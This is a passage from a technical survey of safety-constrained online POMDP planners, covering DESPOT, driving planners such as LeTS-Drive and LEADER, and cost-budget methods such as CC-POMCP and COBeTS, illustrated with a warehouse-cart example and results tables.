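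The same thing can hide a hazard from the cart. Suppose its sensor returns one of 50 distances but is no better at detecting a pallet, so each distance has about ten scenarios. After a distance that suggests a clear corridor, the true chance of a blockage is still 4.2%, but about 65% of such groups of ten scenarios contain no blocked one. With a collision penalty of 200, the cart should detour at once. The search instead values LOOK at about 5.8, because it plans to go only where its sampled scenarios contain no pallet, so it predicts no collisions.

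Replanning limits the damage here. After the real reading, the planner draws 500 new scenarios for the new belief, finds that about 21 of them are blocked, and detours, so the cart has wasted only the step it spent looking. In Adventurer, the first move is the dangerous one, so replanning comes too late.

### Regularisation and pruning

DESPOT's remedy is to penalise large policies. The size |π| of a policy is the number of nodes at which it chooses an action, and the default policy has size 0. The planner maximises

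V̂_π(b₀) − λ_reg |π|

where V̂_π(b₀) is the policy's average discounted reward over the sampled scenarios, and λ_reg is a weight that has nothing to do with the price λ on cost. On the version of Adventurer with 50 values, regularisation raised the average reward from −6.06 to 0, the best possible.

The penalty also lets the planner prune the tree. Searching below a node can gain at most the gap between the node's upper bound and the value of its default policy, multiplied by the discount and by the node's share of the scenarios. If this maximum gain is no more than λ_reg times the number of nodes on the path from that node to a descendant, the descendant cannot be part of the best regularised policy, so the planner stops searching there and uses the default policy.

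Ye and colleagues chose λ_reg for each problem from 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, using separate training runs. On RockSample, which has three observations, 0 worked best. On partially observable Pac-Man, which has 1,024 observations, setting λ_reg to 0.1 raised the score from 270 to 318.

Regularisation affects safety because it pushes the planner towards its default policy. Suppose that a warning appears in 5 of 500 scenarios and λ_reg is 0.1. Adding a one-step response to the warning is then worthwhile only if it beats the default policy by more than 10 on average in those five scenarios. A response that avoids a 10% chance of a collision with a penalty of 50 gains only 5, so the planner follows the default policy after the warning.

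The cart's behavior depends heavily on the default policy. If the default is DETOUR, the LOOK plan has size 2 and scores 5.76 − 2λ_reg, so any weight above 0.88 makes the cart detour. If the default is GO, a weight of 10 sends the cart down the corridor without looking, because every alternative is penalized too heavily for its size. A designer who tunes λ_reg for reward could raise or lower the collision risk without noticing.

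### How much the theorem guarantees

Ye and colleagues justify the size penalty with a bound on how far the sample can mislead the planner. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, which a designer can arrange by adding a constant. Their Theorem 3.1 covers every policy that the search could derive from K sampled scenarios with depth D. With probability at least 1 − τ, all of these policies satisfy

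V_π(b₀) ≥ [(1 − α) / (1 + α)] · V̂_π(b₀) − [R_max / ((1 + α)(1 − γ))] · [ln(4/τ) + |π| ln(KD|A||Z|)] / (αK)

In words, a policy's true value is at least a fixed fraction of its estimated value, minus an error term that grows with the size of the policy and shrinks as K grows. Raising the constant α, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks the error term but also lowers the fraction. The error term grows only logarithmically with the numbers of actions and observations, so planning may still work with a million possible observations if a small policy performs well.

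A second theorem shows that the policy with the best regularised score does nearly as well as any small policy. The number of scenarios needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of that small policy.

The bound is very loose at the settings that planners use. Take a policy of size 10, with K = 500, D = 90, five actions, 30 observations, α = 0.5 and τ = 0.05:

- ln(4/τ) = 4.4
- |π| ln(KD|A||Z|) = 10 × ln(6,750,000) = 157.3
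- the error term = (4.4 + 157.3) / (1.5 × 250) = 0.43

The error term is 0.43 of R_max / (1 − γ), the full range of possible returns, and the other term keeps only a third of the estimated value. The lower bound is therefore negative even for a policy with a perfect score in the sample, which is uninformative because returns are never negative. No choice of α fixes this. K has to reach about 660 before the theorem gives a positive lower bound for such a policy.

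The theorem can be applied to safety by giving a run the maximum return if it has no failure and zero otherwise. If a policy never fails in 500 scenarios, the theorem's lower bound on its success rate is 1/3 − 0.43, which is negative, so the theorem cannot certify any limit on the failure rate. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% this way would take about 21 million scenarios, even with the best choice of α and no failures in the sample.

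For a single policy chosen in advance, 299 fresh simulations without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%. The theorem requires so many more because it covers every policy the search might have picked after seeing the sample. A planner can therefore search on one set of scenarios and check the chosen policy on another. The 95% confidence no longer holds if the planner keeps trying new policies until one passes.

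### DESPOT and POMCP compared

In the main comparison published as of 2017, each online planner had one second per step. DESPOT used 500 scenarios, except in Pac-Man, where it used 100 to stay within the time limit. Ye and colleagues tuned λ_reg for DESPOT and the exploration constant for POMCP on each problem. Higher scores are better. Tag is a simpler version of Laser Tag in which the robot knows its own position.

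| Problem | POMCP | DESPOT | SARSOP (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | −7.14 | −6.23 | −6.03 |
| Laser Tag | −19.58 | −8.45 | could not run |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 16.80 | 20.93 | 21.47 |
| RockSample, 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 18.10 | 21.75 | 21.56 |
| RockSample, 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks | 12.23 | 18.64 | could not run |
| Pac-Man | 294 | 318 | could not run |

DESPOT scores higher than POMCP in every row, but some of the margin comes from the set-up. DESPOT's lead on the three RockSample problems falls to 0.2, 1.7 and 3.3 when it is compared with the scores that Silver and Veness originally reported for POMCP. In Laser Tag, POMCP's default policy tagged the target only when the robot was in the same cell, and otherwise moved without avoiding walls. POMCP's default policy can depend only on the history, whereas DESPOT's can use a node's scenarios to find the most likely state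 and choose an action for it.

The default policy mattered more than the upper bound in most of these tests. In Pac-Man, with the crude upper bound, DESPOT scored −82 with a default policy that always moved north, 285 with random moves and 316 with a policy that ran from visible ghosts. But a default policy's score when run alone does not reliably predict how well DESPOT will do with it. In Laser Tag, the default policy that led to DESPOT's best result scored −19.77 alone, nearly the worst of the four.

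*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) introduced a planner that beat both POMCP and *HyP-DESPOT* (2018), a parallel version of DESPOT, at every planning time from 0.01 to 1 second on a rock-collecting problem with 625 actions.

A higher reward also doesn't make DESPOT the safer planner. *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025) compared planners in simulated traffic at junctions without signals. DESPOT avoided collisions in 93.3% of runs, the same as the simple QMDP method. POMCP avoided them in 98.9% of runs according to the results table, or about 97.5% according to the text. These are preliminary results from 60 traffic scenarios, so the difference might not hold in a larger test.

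### Collision penalties in driving planners

Driving planners built on DESPOT usually handle safety with a penalty in the reward. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *LeTS-Drive*, steer a simulated vehicle through crowds of pedestrians. If the vehicle hits someone at speed v, the reward is

−1000 × (v² + 0.5)

Each time step and each change of speed has a penalty of 0.1. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) uses the same form for dense city traffic, with a factor of 20 instead of 1000, and a penalty of up to 1 per step for driving below the maximum speed.

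These penalties imply very different tolerances for risk. At 2 metres per second, LEADER penalises a collision by 90 and a step spent standing still by 1. Ignoring discounting, the planner should accept a collision risk of up to about 1.1% to avoid standing still for one step, which lasts a third of a second. LeTS-Drive penalises the same collision by 4,500 and a step by 0.1, so the acceptable risk per step is about 1 in 45,000. Neither planner limits the resulting collision rate.

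Raising the penalty for a hazard helps only if the sampled scenarios include that hazard. The chance that 500 scenarios contain at least one case of a 1-in-45,000 hazard is about 1%, so in most searches the penalty would have no effect, however large it was.

LeTS-Drive had a lower collision rate than the planner that trained it. Cai and colleagues first ran a DESPOT-based planner that chose only the vehicle's speed along a fixed path, and trained two neural networks to imitate it. One network suggests actions, and the other estimates the value of new nodes, replacing the simulated default policy. A search guided by both networks then chose steering and speed together. Over about 1,000 simulated drives per planner, the results were:

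| Planner | Drives with a collision | Drives that reached the goal | Seconds to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over speed only | 0.5% | 99.8% | 43.2 |
| Search over steering and speed, no networks | 1.6% | 77.4% | 33.5 |
| Networks alone, no search | 1.2% | 94.6% | 43.5 |
| LeTS-Drive | 0.2% | 99.8% | 29.6 |

LeTS-Drive had about two collisions to the speed-only search's five, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain in speed is much clearer. A learned value estimate can be too high. It is then no longer a true lower bound, and the search may stop early on a plan that is worse than it looks.

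LeTS-Drive collided in 0.07% to 0.5% of drives on maps its networks had not been trained on. On the third of these maps, the networks without search had no collisions but reached the goal less often than LeTS-Drive.

### Cautious default policies

A default policy that slows down near people makes the search's fallback plan a safe one. Gupta, Hayes and Sunberg (2022), in *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning*, use this approach for a robot crossing a field 100 metres square with up to 400 pedestrians. Their default policy follows a precomputed path to the goal. It speeds up by 1 metre per second when nobody is nearby, slows by the same amount when someone is close, and otherwise holds its speed. They add two further precautions:

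- The actions include a sudden brake that stops the robot at once, with a small penalty to discourage overuse.
- If the robot is moving too close to a person in some scenario, the upper bound for that scenario drops to the collision penalty, which steers the search away from that branch.

The planner had half a second to search at each step, using 100 scenarios and the six nearest pedestrians. Across 1,200 runs with each of two path methods, the robot never moved within a metre of a person. The older approach, which plans a path first and then searches only over speed, was equally safe but slower, averaging 116 seconds in the most crowded open field against 90 for the new planner.

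Gupta and colleagues credit the perfect record to the sudden brake, which all their planners had. Even with this record, each method's true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as about 0.25%. The test conditions were favorable, because the simulated pedestrians moved according to the same model the planner used to predict them, and the robot observed their positions without noise. A stationary robot also counted as safe wherever it stood.

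*Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) uses a similar set-up for a robot intercepting a moving target in a crowd, with only 50 scenarios per step. A hazard with a 1% probability is missing from all 50 about 60% of the time, so the default policy has to handle many hazards that the search never simulated.

### Sampling dangerous behaviour more often

The importance weights that kept blocked corridors in the cart's particle set also work for scenarios. In this method, called importance sampling, the planner draws start states from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones and multiplies each scenario's return by b(s₀) / q(s₀).

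Danesh and colleagues give the distribution with the least sampling noise, which draws each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its return. For the cart with a collision penalty of 50, GO returns 10 in a clear corridor and −40 in a blocked one. Since 0.8 × 10 and 0.2 × 40 both equal 8, the planner should draw a blocked corridor half the time. For DETOUR, which returns 4 either way, the best distribution is the ordinary belief. Because the best distribution depends on the action, a tree with many actions has no single ideal q.

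An earlier planner, IS-DESPOT, by Yuanfu Luo and colleagues, relied on human experts to choose q. This is hard in city traffic, where the dangerous behaviour changes from moment to moment. LEADER instead trains a neural network to choose q. The hidden variable is each nearby driver's intention, meaning the route the driver will take. The network takes the current belief and observation as input and assigns sampling probabilities to the intentions of the 20 nearest road users. During training, the network is adjusted to lower the planner's estimated value, while the planner chooses actions to raise it.

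A fixed policy has the same average value under any q that covers every possibility, so the network should help mainly by exposing hazards that the search would otherwise miss. In one example, a car beside the robot vehicle is more likely to merge right, away from it, than left, into its path. The network puts more weight on the left merge, and the planner slows down.

Over 400 test runs on new routes in a simulator, LEADER collided at a rate of about 7 times per million steps, compared with 14 for DESPOT without a learned q and 16 for DESPOT with a hand-made rule based on time to collision. LEADER also travelled about 13% further than plain DESPOT and braked less often. The hand-made rule did not reduce collisions, even though time to collision is a plausible measure of danger.

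LEADER needed 19 hours of training to overtake the best of the other planners. It also assumes that the vehicle sees every road user accurately, which excludes cases such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Like the cart's filter, it cannot emphasise a danger that the model does not include.

*BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applies importance sampling after a DESPOT search has chosen a manoeuvre, such as a lane change. The planner draws new scenarios, favouring those with dangerous behaviour, and picks the detailed trajectory that does best on a weighted average over them. On real traffic scenes recorded in Shanghai, the collision rate was 1% without importance sampling and 0% with it. It was 2% for a version that considered only the most likely behaviour of other drivers.

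On nuPlan, a standard driving benchmark, BoT-Drive had collisions in 0.81% of 1,118 ordinary scenes, compared with 2.15% for PDM, the winner of the benchmark's 2023 competition. On 272 difficult scenes, the rates were 4.41% and 4.78%, a difference of one scene. Many of BoT-Drive's collisions involved simulated pedestrians who did not react to the vehicle. Without these, its rates were 0% on the ordinary scenes and 1.47% on the difficult ones.

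More recent planners use the same components but run faster. *HyPlan* (2025) extends IS-DESPOT with learned value estimates and stops the search early where the network's confidence is high. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) reports slightly better nuPlan scores for avoiding at-fault collisions than HyP-DESPOT, 99.36 against 98.74 out of 100 on ordinary scenes. Neither line of work lets the designer set the collision rate, which is measured only afterward.

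### Adding a cost budget

No published version of DESPOT seems to enforce a cost budget. The most similar planner is RAO*, which Santana and colleagues built for chance constraints. Like DESPOT, it searches forward with bounds, one on reward and one on execution risk. The risk bound never overestimates the risk, so the planner can discard branches that are certain to be too risky. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) instead checks the policy outside the planner. It queries DESPOT for actions, stores them so that the same history always gets the same action, and uses Storm, a program that verifies probabilistic models, to test the resulting policy against a threshold.

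DESPOT's fixed scenarios suggest a simple way to add a budget. The following is a design worked out from the method's properties, which nobody appears to have built or tested:

1. Sample K scenarios, and store reward and cost separately at each node of the tree.
2. Search with the reward R − λC for some price λ, and record the estimated reward and cost of the policy found.
3. If the cost is over the budget ĉ, raise the price. Otherwise lower it. Repeat, halving the range of prices each time.
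4. Keep the two policies on either side of the budget, and either use the safer one or toss a coin between them.
5. Estimate the cost again on new scenarios before acting.

For the cart with a budget of 0.05 and a multiplier between 0 and 200, the search would first try 100, 50 and 25, which all give the LOOK plan with a cost of 0.03. At 12.5 it would find the GO plan, with a cost of 0.2. These four values are enough to find both plans that the best policy mixes. If the sample has the true proportions, choosing GO 11.8% of the time and LOOK otherwise gives a reward of 7.58, the same as the exact solution.

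Bisection on the cost multiplier works because every search uses the same scenarios, so if each search runs to completion, raising the multiplier never leads to a policy with a higher estimated cost. The searches can also share simulated states and observations, which don't depend on the multiplier. An upper bound computed at one multiplier can be reused at any higher one because cost is never negative.

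Step 2 is the weak point. A search that picks the best policy for a sample tends to pick one whose failures are missing from that sample, so its estimated cost is too low. Even without this bias, an estimate of the LOOK plan's 3% risk from 500 scenarios has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Step 5 removes the bias with little extra computation, since running a fixed policy takes much less than searching for one. Some new scenarios will produce observations that the tree does not contain, and the simulation then has to follow the default policy. An unsafe default policy would therefore raise the estimated cost.

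The other problem is time, since running four searches in one second leaves each at most a quarter of a second. Searches that stop early may not preserve the order of costs that halving relies on. POMCP-based planners avoid repeated searches by using dual ascent, which adjusts the penalty weight during a single search.

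## Meeting a cost budget by adjusting a price during the search

Bisection needs a separate search for every price it tries. CC-POMCP, the planner that Lee and colleagues built for cost budgets, needs only one search and changes the price after every simulation. If the estimated cost Q_C of the best-looking action is above the budget ĉ, the price rises. If it is below, the price falls:

λ ← λ + α (Q_C − ĉ)

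Here α is a step size. This is dual ascent, and it follows from the linear program for constrained POMDPs.

### From the linear program to the price

The linear program chooses the visit counts y(b, a). One constraint per belief makes the visits add up correctly, and one more keeps the total cost within ĉ. Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with one variable for each constraint. If the original has an optimal solution, both programs have the same optimal value. With V(b) as the variable for each belief and λ ≥ 0 as the variable for the budget, the dual is

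minimise V(b₀) + λĉ

subject to V(b) ≥ R(b, a) − λC(b, a) + γ Σ T(b′ | b, a) V(b′) for every b and a

where the sum runs over the possible next beliefs b′, and T(b′ | b, a) is the probability that action a leads from b to b′.

For a fixed λ, the lowest V(b₀) that satisfies these constraints is the solution of Bellman's equation with the reward R − λC. In other words, it is the optimal value V*_λ(b₀) of the POMDP with a price on cost. All that remains is to find the λ that minimises V*_λ(b₀) + λĉ. For the cart with a budget of 0.05, this function has three straight pieces:

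| Price λ | Best plan at that price | V*_λ(b₀) + 0.05λ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16.1 | GO | 10 − 0.15λ |
| 16.1 to 108.7 | LOOK plan | 7.26 + 0.02λ |
| Above 108.7 | DETOUR | 4 + 0.05λ |

The lowest point is at λ = 16.1, where the value is 7.58, the same as the reward of the best policy. The slope of each piece is the budget minus the cost of the plan that is best there, for example 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 for GO. Moving λ against the slope therefore means adding α(V_C − ĉ), where V_C is the expected cost of the best plan. Lee and colleagues prove that the function is always convex and made of straight pieces, so the price cannot get stuck in a false minimum. CC-POMCP replaces V_C with the search's running estimate Q_C. (The price is moving downhill here. The word "ascent" comes from problems stated the other way round, as minimising an objective.)

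### How the price moves on the cart

Suppose the cart's planner has exact values for every plan, a step size of 10 and a starting price λ of 0. GO is the best plan at first. Its cost of 0.2 is over the budget of 0.05, so each update raises λ by 10 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 1.5. After 11 updates, λ is 16.5 and LOOK becomes the best plan. Its cost of 0.03 is under the budget, so each update now lowers λ by 0.2 until GO is best again.

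From then on the price hovers just above 16, and the planner selects GO in 2 of every 17 updates (11.8%), as often as the best policy does. The price can stay level in the long run only if the average cost of the selected plans equals the budget.

With a constant step size, the price never settles. For it to converge, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do if the step size is 10/n at update n. Convergence can then be very slow. The cart's price would need about 26,000 updates to reach 16.1 from 0, and more than 10^181 to reach it from 100, because update n lowers it by only 0.2/n.

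The price typically falls slowly when the cost budget is small. Cost is never negative, so one update can lower the price by at most αĉ, while a single high cost estimate can raise it by many times that. If the price starts too high, or jumps too high early on, the planner will probably still be too cautious when its time runs out. This matters for CC-POMCP because it starts from a random price.

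### One search with CC-POMCP

CC-POMCP repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Draw a state from the root's particles and simulate down the tree. At each node, choose the action with the highest value of Q_R(h, a) − λQ_C(h, a) + κ √( ln N(h) / N(h, a) ), which is POMCP's rule with a price on cost.
2. Pass the simulated reward and the simulated cost back up the path, and update the averages Q_R and Q_C separately.
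3. Find the root action with the highest Q_R − λQ_C, leaving out the exploration bonus.
4. Change λ by α times the difference between that action's Q_C and ĉ, and keep the result within a fixed range.

Storing reward and cost separately lets the planner re-rank every action in the tree as soon as the price changes, without new simulations. But the averages still include simulations run at earlier prices. While the cart's price is below 10.2, going is the better choice even after a "blocked" reading, so LOOK's cost estimate starts close to 0.2 and falls towards 0.03 only as later simulations outweigh the early ones.

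The convergence theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the planner resets its tree after updating the price, but CC-POMCP doesn't reset its tree. Under that assumption, either the update moves the price in the right direction or the cost is already within a margin of the budget that shrinks in proportion to ln t / t, where t is the number of simulations.

The upper limit on λ depends on the slack τ, which is how far some policy can stay below the budget. DETOUR stays 0.05 below the cart's budget and earns 4, and no plan earns more than 10, so λ never has to exceed (10 − 4) / 0.05 = 120. If the budget is zero, there is no slack, and this calculation gives no finite limit.

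The best policy may have to randomise, so choosing the action with the highest score when the search ends is not enough. CC-POMCP treats actions as tied if their scores are close enough, given how often the search has tried them. It then solves a small linear program for the probabilities that bring the expected cost as close to the budget as possible. For the cart, this again gives GO a probability of 11.8%.

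The result depends on how close two scores must be to count as tied. If GO and LOOK have 10,000 visits each and the tolerance constant is 1, their scores must differ by less than 0.06, which requires a price within about 0.36 of 16.1. With a constant step size of 10, the price is outside that range most of the time, so the search would usually return LOOK alone, which is safe but gives up the extra 0.32 of reward.

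### The budget after a real step

Suppose the cart draws LOOK and the sensor reads "clear". The planner now needs a budget for the rest of the task, and the paper gives two different rules for setting it. According to the text, the new budget is the expected cost of the optimal policy from the new belief. That is 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042 after "clear" and 0 after "blocked". Algorithm 1 in the same paper computes

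ĉ ← [ ĉ − π(a|h) c̄(h, a) − Σ π(a′|h) Q_C(h, a′) ] / ( γ π(a|h) )

where π(a|h) is the probability of the action taken, c̄(h, a) is its average immediate cost, and the sum covers the actions that the planner might have drawn instead. For the cart this is (0.05 − 0.118 × 0.2) / 0.882 = 0.03.

The rules differ because the formula leaves out the observation. Its 0.03 is the average of 0.042 and 0, weighted by how often each reading occurs. With a budget of 0.03, the cart can go only 71% of the time when the reading is "clear". It also goes 5% of the time when the reading is "blocked", because a planner that maximises reward will use whatever budget it has. The expected cost of the whole trip is still 0.05, but the expected reward falls from 7.58 to 6.57.

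The formula can also lead the agent to exceed its budget. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) gives an example with a budget of 0.5 and an action that leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent can gain more reward at an expected cost of 0.5. The second state always costs 1, so the agent must incur no cost in the first to stay within the budget. But the formula sets the budget to 0.5 in both states, so the agent incurs a cost of 0.5 in the first state and the total expected cost is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

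Their planner, T-UCT, gives each outcome its own budget, and the weighted average of these budgets equals the budget for the chosen action. In the cart example, the budgets are 0.042 and 0, the same as under the rule in the text of the CC-POMCP paper. Such a rule needs an accurate cost estimate for the observation that arrives. If a sensor returns a distance, the exact reading may not be in the tree, so the planner has no estimate for it. When T-UCT has not yet simulated an outcome, it subtracts the immediate cost from the budget and divides by γ.

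Later planners often apply that subtraction to every outcome. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which learns policies from recorded data, calls it the most intuitive rule but replaces it when outcomes are random. Its "soft" version keeps the expected future cost within the budget for every combination of state and budget.

### Results on RockSample and Pong

Lee and colleagues tested CC-POMCP on a version of RockSample in which every sensor reading and every action with a negative reward costs 1, with a budget of 1. They compared it with CALP, an offline solver that had ten minutes to plan, and with a simple baseline that ran POMCP but blocked any action whose estimated cost exceeded the budget. The average discounted costs were:

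| RockSample problem | CC-POMCP | CALP | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks | 0.79 | 0.78 | 12.74 |
| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 0.56 | 1.20 | 13.92 |
| 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 0.09 | no result | 15.29 |
| 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks | 0.69 | no result | 16.27 |

On the smallest problem, CALP earned slightly more reward than CC-POMCP (12.77 against 11.36). On the next one, CALP's policy broke the budget. CC-POMCP kept to the budget on all four problems, but used only 9% of it on the 11 × 11 grid. Since readings use up the budget, CC-POMCP probably skipped rocks it could have checked.

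A conference reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper thought RockSample was a weak test because learning about one rock gives the robot no information about the others, so the problem splits into many small, easy POMDPs joined by a route. The same reviewer called the other large test, the video game Pong, contrived.

In Pong, the planner has access to the game's full memory, so no part of the state is hidden. The cost is 0 while the paddle is in the central fifth of the screen, 1 in the areas on either side of that region and 2 near the edges, so the budget limits how far the paddle can stray from the center.

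| Budget | Average cost | Average score (planner–opponent) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 133.0 | 21.0–0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7–1.4 |
| 50 | 49.95 | 20.7–2.8 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2–13.2 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2–20.1 |

At budgets of 100 and 50, the costs almost exactly matched the budget, which is good evidence that the price works as it should in theory. The overshoot at 30 is within the reported error. At 20, the planner exceeded the budget by 27% and lost nearly every point. A paddle that stays in the centre incurs no cost, so a budget of 20 was probably achievable, but the search failed to find a policy that met it.

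### Removing actions instead of pricing them

The baseline blocks actions that look too costly, yet its RockSample costs were 13 to 16 times the budget. Its early cost estimates come from rollouts, which often break the budget, so every action looks unsafe. The baseline then blocks them all and picks one at random. These random choices in the tree keep the estimates high, so the search never recovers.

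The cart example is a milder case of this. If the rollouts choose GO or DETOUR at random after a reading, LOOK's first cost estimates average 0.1. That is over the budget of 0.05, so the planner blocks LOOK and takes the detour for a reward of 4. A high price also steers the search away from LOOK at this stage, but the exploration bonus makes the search try it again later.

Blocking works much better with good cost estimates. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) learns them before deployment, for problems with a visible state. It runs a planner in an accurate simulator at many different prices, which produces both safe and unsafe runs near the limit, and uses these runs to train a group of neural networks, called a safety critic, to predict future cost. At deployment there is no price to tune. When the search expands a node, it adds the cost of the path so far to the critic's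 prediction and drops any action whose total exceeds the budget.

They compared C-MCTS with CC-MCP, the version of CC-POMCP for fully observable problems. In their version of RockSample, each sensor reading costs 1, and the state includes the current probability that each rock is good.

| RockSample problem | CC-MCP, about 1 million simulations | C-MCTS, about 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks | 13.72 | 13.93 |
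| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 9.83 | 11.0 |
| 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 5.26 | 7.14 |

The comparison leaves out training time and the time each simulation spends running the networks. Even so, a thousandfold difference in simulations suggests that most of CC-MCP's computation goes into finding the price.

C-MCTS ignores its learned critic's prediction and allows the action when the critic's networks disagree too much. Requiring closer agreement therefore makes the planner less safe, because it discards more warnings. On the 7 × 7 problem, C-MCTS exceeded its cost budget with a disagreement threshold of 0.1 but stayed within it with a threshold of 0.5. A planner that blocked actions whenever its networks disagreed too much would err toward caution instead.

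Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested what happens when the planner's model is wrong. In a grid with unsafe squares, wind pushes the agent down with probability 0.3 in some cells. Both planners searched with a model that had no wind, but C-MCTS's critic had trained in a simulator with a wind probability of 0.25. CC-MCP sometimes took the windy route and entered unsafe squares, despite running a million simulations per decision. C-MCTS used 512 simulations, always took the other route and had no violations in 100 runs. Only C-MCTS had information about the wind, so the test mainly shows that an accurate simulator is still useful when it is too slow to run during online planning.

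The accurate simulator can also have errors. When the RockSample training simulator overestimated the sensor's accuracy by up to 32.5%, the critic gave the readings too much weight and the rover exceeded its cost limit. The rover behaved more safely when the error was at most 11.7%.

### Continuous sensors and minimal costs

CC-POMCP has the same problem with continuous observations as POMCP. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer therefore added the price to the two planners that keep weighted particles in each node. CPOMCPOW is POMCPOW with separate reward and cost estimates and dual ascent at the root, and CPFT-DPW changes PFT-DPW in the same way. Both use progressive widening to limit the size of the tree.

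They also introduced minimal-cost propagation, in which each node passes the cost of its lowest-cost action up the tree. An ordinary average includes the cost of actions that the search tried only to explore, which inflates the estimate. Suppose the cart's search picks the wrong action after a reading 10% of the time. With ordinary averaging, LOOK's cost is then 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.044 instead of 0.03, and the price falls by 0.06 per update instead of 0.2.

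Using minimal costs corrects an overly cautious estimate, but the new estimate can be too optimistic because the agent often won't take the lowest-cost action. DETOUR is available after either reading, so LOOK's estimated cost becomes 0. By the planner's estimate, the cart can go without looking 25% of the time and still meet the budget of 0.05. If the cart then goes after every "clear" reading, its real cost is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.0725, which is 45% over budget.

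### One price for every belief

CC-POMCP sets the price at the root and uses it everywhere in the tree. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the search short-sighted. In their example, a high price leads the search to a cautious branch with little reward, and a low price leads it to a rewarding branch that exceeds the budget. The best plan within the budget lies between the two, and no single price makes the search explore it.

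The same thing happens in the cart example if the penalty for LOOK rises from 1 to 3.5. The LOOK plan is then worth 4.76 at a cost of 0.03. Choosing GO without looking on 15% of trips and DETOUR on the rest has the same cost and is worth 4.9, so at every price either GO or DETOUR scores higher than LOOK. With the full budget of 0.05, the planner chooses GO on a quarter of trips and gets an average reward of 5.5.

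That is the right answer for a budget on expected cost, where the duality argument guarantees that one price is enough if the planner can randomize. The objection is much stronger if the designer wants a fixed plan or a limit that holds at every belief, because the LOOK plan is then the best choice and the planner never finds it with a single price.

Stocco and colleagues give each history h its own price λ(h), a method they call recursive dual ascent:

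1. A new node starts with its parent's price.
2. As a simulation moves down the tree, it carries the remaining budget with it, subtracting the average immediate cost of each action and dividing by γ.
3. On the way back up, each node compares the estimated cost of the chosen action with its own remaining budget and adjusts its own price.

A plus sign marks the modified planners. The cost budgets were 0.9 for a version of Tiger, 0.1 for Light Dark with a forbidden region, and 0 for Spillpoint, in which the agent injects carbon dioxide underground and must avoid leaks. There were 100 runs each of Tiger and Light Dark, and 10 of Spillpoint.

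| Problem | Planner | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | CC-POMCP | −4.83 | 0.66 | 59% |
| Tiger | CC-POMCP+ | −16.17 | 0.30 | 27% |
| Light Dark | CPOMCPOW | 30.31 | 0.092 | 10% |
| Light Dark | CPOMCPOW+ | 28.00 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Spillpoint | CPOMCPOW | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Spillpoint | CPOMCPOW+ | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

In Light Dark, local prices raised the share of simulations that went to the best first move from 49% to 63%. The planner then chose that move 82% of the time instead of 65%.

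The last column can mislead, because the constraint limits the average cost and not the cost of each run. On Tiger, the ordinary CC-POMCP met its constraint, averaging 0.66 against a budget of 0.9, and earned far more reward than the modified version. Local prices roughly halved the number of high-cost runs, which many designers would want, but a different constraint would specify that goal more directly. On Spillpoint the difference is one run out of ten, since there is no budget to share out and one high price works as well as many.

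Local prices also converge more slowly, since each is updated using only the few simulations that reach its node. The remaining budget in step 2 has the same flaw as the formula in Algorithm 1, because it does not depend on the observation.

### A budget met only in the limit

Another reviewer of the CC-POMCP paper raised the most serious objection, which is that a hard constraint must hold during execution but that a budget is equivalent to a price only for the optimal policy. POMCP finds an approximate policy in limited time, so nothing guarantees that the agent stays within its budget. Stocco and colleagues say their own planners also lack safety guarantees at any given stopping time.

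One approach is to build the search from parts that are already safe. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) introduces COBeTS, which searches over options instead of single actions. An option is a small controller that runs until a stopping condition holds, such as "move towards the light until the position estimate is accurate enough". COBeTS simulates each option to its end with a particle filter and uses dual ascent to choose among them.

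Options make the tree much smaller. With 7 actions, 10 observations and 12 steps, a full tree has 70¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²² branches. If each option lasts four steps and the branching factor stays at 70, the tree has only three decisions and 70³ = 343,000 branches.

The paper proves that COBeTS meets its budget whenever the search stops, provided that every option it considers can keep to the budget the planner gives it. The guarantee depends mostly on that condition. If the robot has used up its budget, it needs an option with zero expected cost from wherever it is. The cart has DETOUR, but a robot in a narrow passage may have no such option, and more search cannot create one.

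In Light Dark with only feasible options, COBeTS kept within its budget even with very few simulations, while CPFT-DPW did so only as the number of simulations grew. The full comparison also included Spillpoint and Roomba, in which a robot that is unsure of its position must reach a goal without crossing a forbidden area. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost:

| Problem | Budget | COBeTS | CPFT-DPW | CPOMCPOW |
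|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 0.1 | 68.6; 0.027 | 5.9; 0 | −9.2; 0.032 |
| Spillpoint | 0.000001 | 3.40; 0 | 1.50; 0 | 1.51; 0.00001 |
| Roomba, bump sensor | 0.1 | 5.73; 0.038 | −4.76; 0.036 | −3.76; 0 |
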